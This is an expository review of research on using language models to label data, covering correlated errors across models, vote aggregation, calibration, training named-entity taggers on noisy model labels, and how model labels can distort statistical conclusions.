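*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a discouraging result from a test of 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 scored only 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

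The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which seems too strong when there are no labels to show which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting would have been a mistake only for someone who already had good reason to choose one of the top four.

Flawed questions also caused some of the shared errors. Several referred to a document the models did not receive, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. An unclear codebook could cause shared annotation errors in the same way.

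The pattern holds for many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

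Kohli's test is closer to annotation. The nine models, from seven companies, labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair's errors and converted the average, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 2.2. Adding more models with similar correlations could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

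The vote was right on 72.0% of the examples, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote's predicted accuracy would have been 94%. On two other datasets, the vote was 2.5 and 6.5 points worse than the best model. Dawid and Skene's method did not help on the main dataset, where it scored 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

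Kohli deliberately included many examples on which human annotators disagree, so some of the errors are defensible readings. But even on examples where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

Disagreement still helped identify wrong labels. The majority label was right on 90.9% of the unanimous examples and 63.1% of the others. A person who checked only the examples with disagreement would have seen about 90% of the majority vote's errors, but had to read 68% of the data.

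Choosing models from different companies makes less difference than one might expect. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a larger drop in correlation may not help much. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability:

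p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models have an error rate of 20%. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the rate of shared errors to 6.8%. More accurate models can therefore be a better choice than more varied ones.

Shared errors also appear when current models apply a detailed codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify why pupils gave wrong answers in maths tutoring sessions. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human labels. The models tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding, even when the dialogue contained too little evidence for any diagnosis.

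The sample had only 100 cases and deliberately favoured difficult categories. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements, so the human labels are an uncertain standard. Even so, the models' agreement with one another clearly overstates their agreement with the human labels.

A majority vote can also lose accuracy when one model is much worse than the others. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label whether passages in company accounts satisfied particular accounting rules. People then labelled 8,837 cases on which the models had disagreed. GPT-4.1 had answered "not complied" in 95.5% of them. The majority vote scored 0.671 on weighted F1 (an average of the labels' F1 scores that gives common labels more weight), below Gemini's 0.713.

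Dawid and Skene's method gave the same score as the majority vote, because three models provide too little information to estimate the method's many error rates. MACE, a simpler label model that estimates one overall reliability for each source, reached 0.722. Another 11,161 cases had unanimous labels that nobody checked, so the number of shared errors among them is unknown.

Voting looks better in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, where Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) labelled nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election. They tested six models from three families and merged the labels of the best three by majority vote. Measured against crowd workers' labels, recall ranged from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation. Agreement within the best combination of models was 0.70 on a statistic similar to kappa, compared with 0.62 within the best combination of crowd workers.

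The high recall suggests that such labels can identify most of the posts people would mark, at least in some categories. But recall does not count false labels, and models that make the same mistakes would also agree often. Voting is most likely to help when the models are about equally accurate and nobody knows which is best.

### Correcting for shared mistakes

A label model can drop the assumption that errors are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this for yes-or-no labels by adding a term for each pair of models:

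log-odds of "yes" = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Jⱼ is 1 if model j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second can give less weight to agreement between two models that tend to make the same mistakes. The method learns all the parameters from unlabelled votes.

They also proved that, in some cases, a method that assumes independence keeps mislabeling a fixed share of examples however many models vote, even if each model is better than chance. With the correct dependencies, accuracy approaches 100% as more models vote.

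They tested it with six models:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Is a summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

These gains are large for a method that uses no human labels, but the comparison covers only ways of combining votes, so the best single model might have done as well. The method also needs a lot of data, since six models form 15 pairs. The experiments used 1,000 to 3,000 examples per task, far more than most rare entity types have. Kohli tried a different correction for correlated errors and found it unstable, since it clearly helped on one dataset and hurt on another. For now, it seems sensible to check any such correction on a small labelled sample.

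No correction can detect a wrong label that produces exactly the same votes as a correct one. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that when annotators and reviewers share a lasting bias, a system that treats repeated checks of a label as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

For example, suppose a reviewing model approves 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. Each approval triples the odds that a label is correct, so five approvals turn even odds into 243 to 1. Now suppose an annotator labels "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, when it should be miscellaneous under the CoNLL-2003 codebook. If the reviewer tends to make the same error as the annotator, it may approve this wrong label 90% of the time too, and then five approvals leave the odds unchanged.

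JABER tracks the possibility that reviewers share a bias and determines when to stop repeating a check and get a new label or a final ruling instead. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by 4.65% on average, compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The method requires an estimate of how shared bias affects the reviewers, which is difficult to get without human labels.

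### Looking for contradictions

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the correct answers. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of these shared contradictions as a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

One study tested whether contradictions in models' answers can reveal errors that two models share, using 15 open models on five datasets. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, it found that contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers contained no contradiction.

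When the codebook allows only one type per entity, a project could ask a model separately whether "Permian" is a location and whether it is miscellaneous. If the model answers yes to both, the project has found an error with little effort. But a model that consistently treats "Permian" as a location would pass, even if that label is wrong. The test is therefore better at finding inconsistent answers than consistent misreadings of the codebook.

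### Does confidence identify the wrong labels?

Confidence can be a probability included in the model's answer, or a figure computed from its word probabilities or from repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues used word probabilities to choose which sentences to send back for correction. This only requires wrong labels to have lower confidence than correct ones. Calibration is stricter, requiring labels with 80% confidence, for example, to be right 80% of the time.

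Akasukpe and colleagues measured calibration on the cases where their three models disagreed. They grouped the labels by stated probability, compared each group's average probability with the share that were right, and averaged the gaps:

| Model | Accuracy | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.183 | 0.811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.672 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.737 | 0.215 |

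If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its average stated probability was about 99%, although it was right less than a fifth of the time. The models look worse on these cases than they would on the whole dataset, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

The researchers tried to correct the probabilities without human labels by adjusting each model's confidence to fit the consensus. This adjustment identified GPT-4.1 as the least reliable model and reduced its calibration gap to 0.508. But it made Claude's calibration worse and rated Claude above Gemini, although Gemini was more accurate.

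Another of their experiments tests more directly whether confidence shows which label to trust. They trained a classifier on human labels to choose the final label from the three models' probabilities. It scored 0.727, barely more than Gemini alone. Adding information about the text's content, along with some tuning, raised the score to 0.817. In this task, the subject of a passage was a much better guide to which model was right than the models' stated confidence.

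Consistency across repeated runs is also an unreliable sign that a label is correct. Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* The rank correlation between a model's consistency and its correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Consistency was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident but not more accurate.

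A second model can help find wrong answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another. On three question-answering benchmarks, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It should work less well when both models make the same mistake, because the second model will also give the wrong answer a high probability.

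Gorbett and colleagues tested this harder case by trying to find errors among claims that two models had both accepted. They used small classifiers that read each model's internal states, and ranked the claims by the confidence of the less certain classifier. A randomly chosen error ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct claim 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached 82%, but fell to 64–66% on datasets not used in training. At that level, confidence can help a project decide which labels a person should check first, but many wrong labels will still rank near the bottom.

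## What happens to a model trained on these labels?

A student model (a smaller model trained on a larger model's labels) is usually about as accurate as those labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, but the student learns mistakes that follow a pattern, and language models make many of them. The main reason to train a student anyway is speed. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) measured 2,744 words a second for a small tagger, compared with an estimated 2 to 15 for open language models prompted to do the same job.

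### What is an imperfect label worth?

*Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to estimate how useful an incidental signal will be before training on it. The measure, PABI, is based on how far the signal narrows the set of possible ways to tag text. It runs from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for one as good as gold labels.

With nine tags (O, plus B and I for each of four entity types), there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to tag ten words. If eight words have correct labels and two have none, 9² = 81 ways remain. If all ten words have labels but two are wrong, and nobody knows which two, there are 45 possible pairs of words and 8 × 8 other tags for each pair, so 2,880 ways remain. Wrong labels leave more uncertainty than missing ones because they cast doubt on the correct labels too.

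The practical version of PABI is:

PABI = √(1 − H / ln |C|)

Here |C| is the number of possible labellers, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains once the signal is available. The formula comes from a theoretical upper limit on a trained model's error on new data. The square root appears in that limit, and He and colleagues also found that including it made PABI fit their experiments better.

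For partial labels, where a share ηₚ of the words has no label:

PABI = √(1 − ηₚ)

For noisy labels, where a share ηₙ is wrong and there are L tags:

PABI = √(1 − [ηₙ ln(L − 1) − ηₙ ln ηₙ − (1 − ηₙ) ln(1 − ηₙ)] / ln L)

The expression in square brackets is the uncertainty about each word's tag. Its first term covers which other tag is correct if the label is wrong, and the remaining terms cover whether the label is wrong.

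With nine tags, if 20% of the labels are missing, the result is √0.8 = 0.89. If 20% are wrong instead, the expression in brackets is 0.916 and ln 9 is 2.197, which gives 0.76. By this measure, about 42% of the labels would have to be missing to do as much damage as having 20% of them wrong.

He and colleagues tested PABI on OntoNotes, a dataset with 18 entity types. They gave a simple tagger about 31,000 correctly labelled words and another 274,000 with various kinds of imperfect labels. The tagger's F1 was 38% when the larger set had no labels and 61% when all of its labels were correct. Across the kinds of imperfect labels, the correlation between PABI and the tagger's relative improvement was 0.92.

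That is a strong result for a formula that needs no training runs. But PABI may predict poorly when a project already has plenty of gold labels or an accurate model, because there is little left to improve. It also doesn't account for how many words are labeled O, which is 88% in OntoNotes. One signal there scored 0.90 on PABI but brought a relative improvement of only 0.70.

### Unmarked words

When a language model misses an entity, its words get the tag O, and in ordinary training the omission then acts as a wrong label. Since missing labels do less harm than wrong ones, He and colleagues recommend treating missing labels as unknown instead of as O. They cite an earlier experiment on partly annotated NER data as support.

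Nobody knows which unmarked words are omissions. A program could treat every unmarked word as unknown, but then the student model would have no examples of non-entities and training would not penalize it for marking every word, so those examples have to come from another source.

Graehl tried this while building a tagger that finds personal information for redaction. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, labelled 1,652 texts, which supplied 10% of the training examples. It labelled rather sparsely, marking only 82% as many spans in a separate comparison as GPT-6 Luna, which labelled most of the project's later data. The tagger could still learn what ordinary words look like from fully labelled texts in the rest of the training data.

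Ignoring the unmarked words in Gemma's texts, instead of treating them as O (outside any entity), raised recall by 2.8 percentage points and F1 by 1.5, and lowered precision by 0.3. These scores count characters, not whole entities. Giving the unmarked words 5% or 20% of their normal weight led to lower recall and F1 than ignoring them completely.

This is what PABI would predict, although the test was small. It compared two training runs with one, on development data, and showed no clear improvement in choosing each entity's detailed type. It also required fully labelled text from another source.

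The same reasoning applies when a project combines datasets with different label sets. A corpus whose annotators never marked phone numbers gives no evidence that a phone number is not personal information. Graehl therefore counted unmarked text in each human-labelled corpus as O only for the types that corpus covered.

### Random mistakes and real ones

PABI's formula for noisy labels assumes that mistakes are random and that every wrong tag is equally likely. Hangfeng He and colleagues left noise that depends on the text for future work, but language models produce this kind of noise. A model that mislabels "French" as a location in one sentence will probably make the same mistake in the next.

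In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared how real and artificial label errors affect a trained tagger. They collected labels from six sources for the same 5,885 news sentences from CoNLL-2003, trained a tagger on each set, and tested it against carefully corrected labels. For each source, they also made two artificial sets with about the same share of wrong tags. In one, they replaced tags at random. In the other, they chose which words to mislabel at random but matched how often the source confused each tag with each other tag.

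The table shows the students' F1. Noise is 100 minus the F1 of the training labels:

| Source of the labels | Noise | Real mistakes | Same confusions, random words | Completely random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 annotators | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, correct label used if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Matching to a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
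| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Rules, name lists and other taggers | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

With clean labels, the student scored 94.0. GPT-3.5 was the noisiest source, but it is an old model and its prompt contained a single fixed example, so the 45.6% is weak evidence about labels made today. Comparing the figures across each row is more useful.

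For the GPT-3.5 set, completely random mistakes lowered the student's score by only 4.3 points. Reproducing GPT-3.5's confusions between tags lowered it by another 21.1, and putting the mistakes on the words where GPT-3.5 really made them lowered it by a further 6.0. Most of the loss therefore came from repeatedly confusing the same categories. The student trained on GPT-3.5's labels reached 95% precision and 98% recall on persons, but only 13% and 12% on the miscellaneous category. PABI depends only on the share of wrong tags, so it would be about the same for all three versions of these labels.

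The students' mistakes also resembled those in their training labels. Missed entities made up 65% of the errors in the knowledge base's labels and 65% of the errors made by the student trained on them. In a German version of the experiment, false mentions made up 70% of the errors in GPT-3.5's labels and 62% of the student's errors.

Some older methods stop training early, on the theory that a student learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw this with artificial mistakes, where the student agreed better with the true labels than with the wrong training labels for the first few passes through the data. With real mistakes, it began to fit the wrong labels immediately. Even stopping at the best moment, which they could find only by looking at the clean test labels, raised the GPT-3.5 student's score by just one point.

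### Newer labels

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem in August 2026. For *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, they and a colleague labelled four datasets with two newer open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, using several kinds of prompt. On the CoNLL-2003 sentences, gpt-oss-120b produced much better labels than GPT-3.5 had, but the result depended heavily on the prompt:

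| Prompt | F1 of the labels | Missing mentions | False mentions | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 85.0 | 27.2% | 16.1% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| EvoPrompt (refined automatically in rounds) | 80.5 | 20.7% | 18.9% | 50.2% | 10.2% |
| Basic | 75.1 | 17.0% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 8.0% |

(The last four columns are shares of all errors.)

Most of the basic prompt's errors were false mentions, while half of EvoPrompt's were wrong types. The errors also varied by subject. On BC5CDR, a set of medical abstracts with only two types, chemicals and diseases, the labels had F1 scores of 70 to 74. Missing mentions made up 49% to 63% of the errors there, and wrong types less than 1%. The labels for OntoNotes, which has 18 types, had the lowest F1 scores, 61 to 71.

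The students ended up close to the models that had labelled their data:

| Dataset | Prompted model | Student trained on model labels | Student trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| CoNLL-2003 sentences | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia articles) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

In each case the student scored within about three points of the prompted model, and clean labels would have added another 9 to 17 points. The students were capable of doing better, so the quality of the labels limited their scores.

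A very small student model can score further below its training labels. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, averaged an F1 of only 62.2 on Wikigold with ordinary training, although the F1 of its labels ranged from 73 to 80.

### Ignoring doubtful words

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting* tries to reduce the damage by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. The new loss leaves out words whose labels look doubtful. During training, it works like this:

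1. The student predicts a tag for each word. If the prediction matches the label, the word counts as usual.
2. If they differ, the program checks how confident the student is in its own prediction. Above a threshold, the word still counts. Below it, the program ignores the word for now.
3. The program sets the threshold by dividing the confidence scores into two overlapping groups, one probably clean and one probably noisy. It repeats this several times as the student improves.

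The method needs no clean labels. It keeps examples where the student confidently disagrees with the label, even though these look the most likely to be mislabeled, because the student may be wrong and need the correction.

The different versions of the loss ignore different disagreements. One considers only words labelled O that the student thinks are entities, which are possible missing mentions. Another considers only words labelled as entities for which the student predicts something else. The table gives DistilBERT's F1, averaged over three sets of labels for each dataset:

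| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Possible missing mentions | Doubtful entity labels | Both, separate thresholds | All disagreements, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| CoNLL-2003 sentences | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset. On Wikigold, the best result (63.5) came from a version that detects only false mentions. That version also achieved the largest gain, 4.6 points, on a set of labels in which 64% of the errors were false mentions. A larger student, XLM-RoBERTa, gained 1.2 to 1.6 points per dataset.

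These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best version for each dataset, and someone without clean labels would not know which one to pick. The recommended default is the version for missing mentions, which gained about 0.65 points on average across the four datasets, but the version for doubtful entity labels lowered F1 on OntoNotes by 2.1 points.

For 9 of the 12 sets of labels, the best version targeted the most common kind of error. A small sample of gold labels would therefore help in choosing a version, because it would show whether most of the model's errors are missed entities or false ones.

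According to the paper, targeting both kinds of error at once does worse than ordinary training because the program then ignores too many words, including many with correct labels. PABI gives a rough idea of the trade-off. For labels that are both partial and noisy, it is the product of the two earlier formulas. Suppose there are nine tags and 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, so PABI is 0.76. If the program ignores 200 labels chosen at random, PABI falls to 0.68. Ignoring 200 labels raises PABI above 0.76 only if more than about 54% of them are wrong.

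When training ignored all of the wrong labels and only those, which were identified using the clean labels, the student did nearly as well as one trained on clean data. But a student quickly learns some wrong labels, and once its predictions match them, a method that looks for disagreement between predictions and labels can't find them.

### When can a student beat its teacher?

In *UniversalNER*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained student models that did considerably better than their teacher, ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT to find entities of any type in passages from a large and varied text collection, then trained two versions of the open model LLaMA on the resulting 45,889 labelled passages, which covered 13,020 entity types. Across 43 NER datasets, the average F1 was 34.9 for ChatGPT, 41.7 for the 7-billion-parameter student and 43.4 for the 13-billion-parameter student.

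The detailed results for seven of the datasets make the victory look less general:

| Dataset | ChatGPT | 7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Movie | 5.3 | 42.4 |
| Restaurant | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| AI | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| Literature | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| Music | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Politics | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| Science | 67.0 | 61.1 |

The student averaged 53.4 and ChatGPT 47.5, but without the movie dataset the averages are 55.3 and 54.5. ChatGPT scored 5.3 on movies, probably more because of the prompt or output format than a lack of film knowledge, since GPT-4o did far better on a movie benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' tests, even without examples.

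The way Zhou and colleagues built the training examples also helped the student. Each example asked about one type, such as "person", and the answer was a list of the matching entities. When the examples covered only types that ChatGPT had found in the passage, the answer was never an empty list, and the student averaged 31.5, far below ChatGPT. Adding questions about types that ChatGPT had not listed, with an empty list as the answer, raised the average to 53.4. The improvement therefore came partly from showing the student when to answer "none", and not only from averaging over ChatGPT's labels.

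The added examples assume that a type is absent whenever ChatGPT didn't mention it. This doesn't conflict with the advice about unmarked words, because it is safer than treating those words as O, which causes an error every time the annotator misses a single entity. The assumption about types fails only if ChatGPT missed every entity of that type in a short passage or gave the type a different name.

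There is a clearer case of a student improving on its labels in Liang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *BOND*. They labelled CoNLL-2003 by matching names against Wikidata and other lists, and then trained a student in two stages:

1. RoBERTa learned from the matched labels for a short time and stopped early.
2. The program discarded the matched labels. The trained model labelled the text itself, giving a probability for each tag, and a new student learned from the labels with high confidence. That student then became the next teacher, and the process repeated.

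The matched labels had an F1 of 71.4. The student reached 75.6 after the first stage and 81.5 after the second, compared with 90.1 for a student trained on gold labels. Precision stayed at about 82%, while recall rose from 64% to 81% as the student learned to recognise names that were missing from the lists.

The student could do this because of what it had learned in pretraining. An identical model without pretraining scored only 36.7 after the first stage. The lists indicated roughly what to mark, and the student's existing knowledge of language, a form of incidental supervision, let it mark names that no list contained.

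A student model seems to copy its teacher's mistakes if it can predict when they will occur, and otherwise to correct them. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 mentions of city names and gets 150 of them wrong. If the mistakes are scattered unpredictably, the student will do best by labelling all the cities as locations, and it will be right where the teacher was wrong. But if the 150 are football teams, as in "Liverpool won again", and the teacher labels them all as locations, the student will learn to do the same, and more training data will make it copy the mistake more reliably.

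BOND's method raised the student's score by about three points with labels from a knowledge base, but when Merdjanovska and colleagues tried it with labels from GPT-3.5, the score fell from 62.6 to 61.0. This may be because misreadings of a codebook are very predictable, while gaps in a list of names are fairly unpredictable, since the sentence around a name doesn't show whether the name is on the list.

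### Paying for clean labels instead

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five other training methods designed for noisy labels. Some remove suspicious sentences or give them less weight, and others discourage the student from memorising. The best average score across the six noisy sets and the clean one was 78.4, compared with 77.2 for ordinary training. For GPT-3.5's labels, the best method reached 65.3, and its results varied a lot from run to run.

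They then tried adding 100 correctly labelled sentences. The student first learned from the noisy labels as usual and then trained a little longer on the clean sentences alone:

| Source of the noisy labels | Noisy labels only | With 100 clean sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 annotators | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers, correct label used if anyone gave it | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| Matching to a knowledge base | 70.8 | 80.2 |
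| Crowd workers, majority vote | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Rules, name lists and other taggers | 65.9 | 71.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 |

The 9.5-point gain for GPT-3.5's labels is far larger than the gain from any of the special training methods, and the same number of human-labelled sentences cost Zhang and colleagues only about $43.

Adding clean sentences will probably help less with current models, because the benefit shrinks as the original labels improve. The best labels from gpt-oss-120b had 15% noise, about the same as the better crowd labels, where clean sentences added only 2.4 points. On the gpt-oss-120b labels, the loss that ignores doubtful entity labels gained 1.6 points with DistilBERT and required no extra annotation. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different student models, but it suggests that the choice between the two methods is closer than it was in 2024.

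Clean sentences can also serve as examples in the labelling prompt, which greatly improved accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It seems sensible to use them there first, because this can prevent a systematic mistake from getting into thousands of labels, where it is hard to detect. The same sentences can then help train the student. Both papers on noisy labels cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that a small clean set is more useful for training a model than for choosing between trained models. Some clean sentences should be kept out of both the prompt and the training data for testing.

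Existing human-labelled datasets can also help, even if their codebooks differ from the project's. Zhou and colleagues handled conflicting definitions by including the dataset's name in each training example. The student could learn, for instance, that one dataset counts pronouns such as "it" as facilities and another does not. This raised F1 for facilities by 22 points. Graehl instead drew 40% of the training examples from four human-annotated collections, after mapping their labels onto the project's own types.

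Adding these human labels raised F1 by ten points on test sets annotated by people but made essentially no difference on test text annotated by language models. Graehl attributes the gain to the different conventions the student model learns from the human labels. A project that tested its student only on machine-made labels would have concluded that the human labels did not help.

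## Can research conclusions rest on these labels?

Research conclusions can rest on a language model's labels if people also label a random sample of the texts and the analysis uses that sample to correct the model's errors. Without this correction, a model that is 95% accurate can make two groups that are the same appear very different. In a test of 2,361 hypotheses, even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time.

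### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two hospitals mention diseases equally often in their records. At each hospital, 200 of 1,000 records mention a disease. Doctors at hospital A use abbreviations such as "PD", and the model misses 50 of the 200. Doctors at hospital B write names out in full, so the model finds all 200, but it also flags 50 records that mention only symptoms.

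| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Records that mention a disease | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by the model | 50 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 50 |
| Model's count | 150 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

According to the model's labels, disease mentions are 10 percentage points more common at hospital B. A standard significance test assumes the labels are correct, so it would give this gap a p-value below one in a million. Labelling more records would lower the p-value further, but the result would still be false.

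A much less accurate model could give the right answer. If, at each hospital, it missed 100 of the 200 records it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 100 others, its accuracy would be 80%, but it would still count 200 at each.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the general condition for an unbiased regression on model labels:

E[Ŷ − Y | X] = 0

Ŷ is the model's label, Y is the correct label, and X stands for the explanatory variables, here the hospital. The errors must average zero at every value of X. In the example they average −0.05 at hospital A and +0.05 at hospital B. (To compare two groups, it is enough for the average error to be the same in both, because equal errors cancel out.)

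Even random mistakes break this condition when the groups really differ. Suppose 30% of one hospital's records mention a disease and 20% of the other's do, and a model flips 15% of the labels at random. Its labels would put the figures at 36% and 29%, shrinking the difference from 10 points to 7. Random mistakes tend to hide real differences, while mistakes that depend on the group can create a false difference, or exaggerate or reverse a real one.

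Yang and Wang simulated this with 10,000 patient records and a drug that causes adverse reactions. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses:

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

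The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value, so evidence that models are as reliable as human coders on average does not show that their labels are safe to use in a regression.

Language models' mistakes often depend on the kind of text. GPT-5 Mini, for example, marked more entities than people did in English but fewer in Korean. A study that used its labels to compare how often texts in the two languages name organisations would therefore partly measure this difference in the model's labelling. Boundary errors matter less for such counts, because marking "defender Joceyln Angloma" instead of "Joceyln Angloma" still adds one person to the total.

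### Same texts, different findings

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with the same texts and statistical analysis, but replaced the human labels with labels from eight language models.

One trial tested a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. When people graded the pupils' essays, the programme's estimated effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. When eight language models graded them, the estimates were all positive but lower, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, even though its grades had a correlation of only 0.65 with the human ones, compared with 0.73 for the model with the highest correlation.

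The other study, of economic news on Russian state television, used labels from crowd workers and found that good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to Russian officials. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, which supported the original finding, disagreed on half of the news items. Deciding who gets the credit in a news report is difficult, and the crowd workers may have made mistakes too, so the reanalysis can't establish which finding is right. But it does show that the choice of model can determine the finding.

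The paper's title refers to the assumption that models with similar benchmark scores are interchangeable. On two question-answering benchmarks, pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers on between 16% and 38% of the questions. More accurate models have less room to disagree, since two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of questions. But in the hospital example, errors in 5% of the labels were enough to create a false finding.

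### How often are the conclusions wrong?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels change a study's conclusions. It used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including several from Gilardi and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

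The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with a logistic regression on the human labels, repeated it on each set of model labels, and checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

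| Source of the labels | False positives | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three. This gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect, so the overall risk is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong.

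The human labels are also an imperfect reference. Some small but real differences may not have reached significance with them, in which case a few of the "false positives" are correct. The false-positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses that narrowly missed significance with human labels. Baumann and colleagues report that allowing for this uncertainty changed their estimates little.

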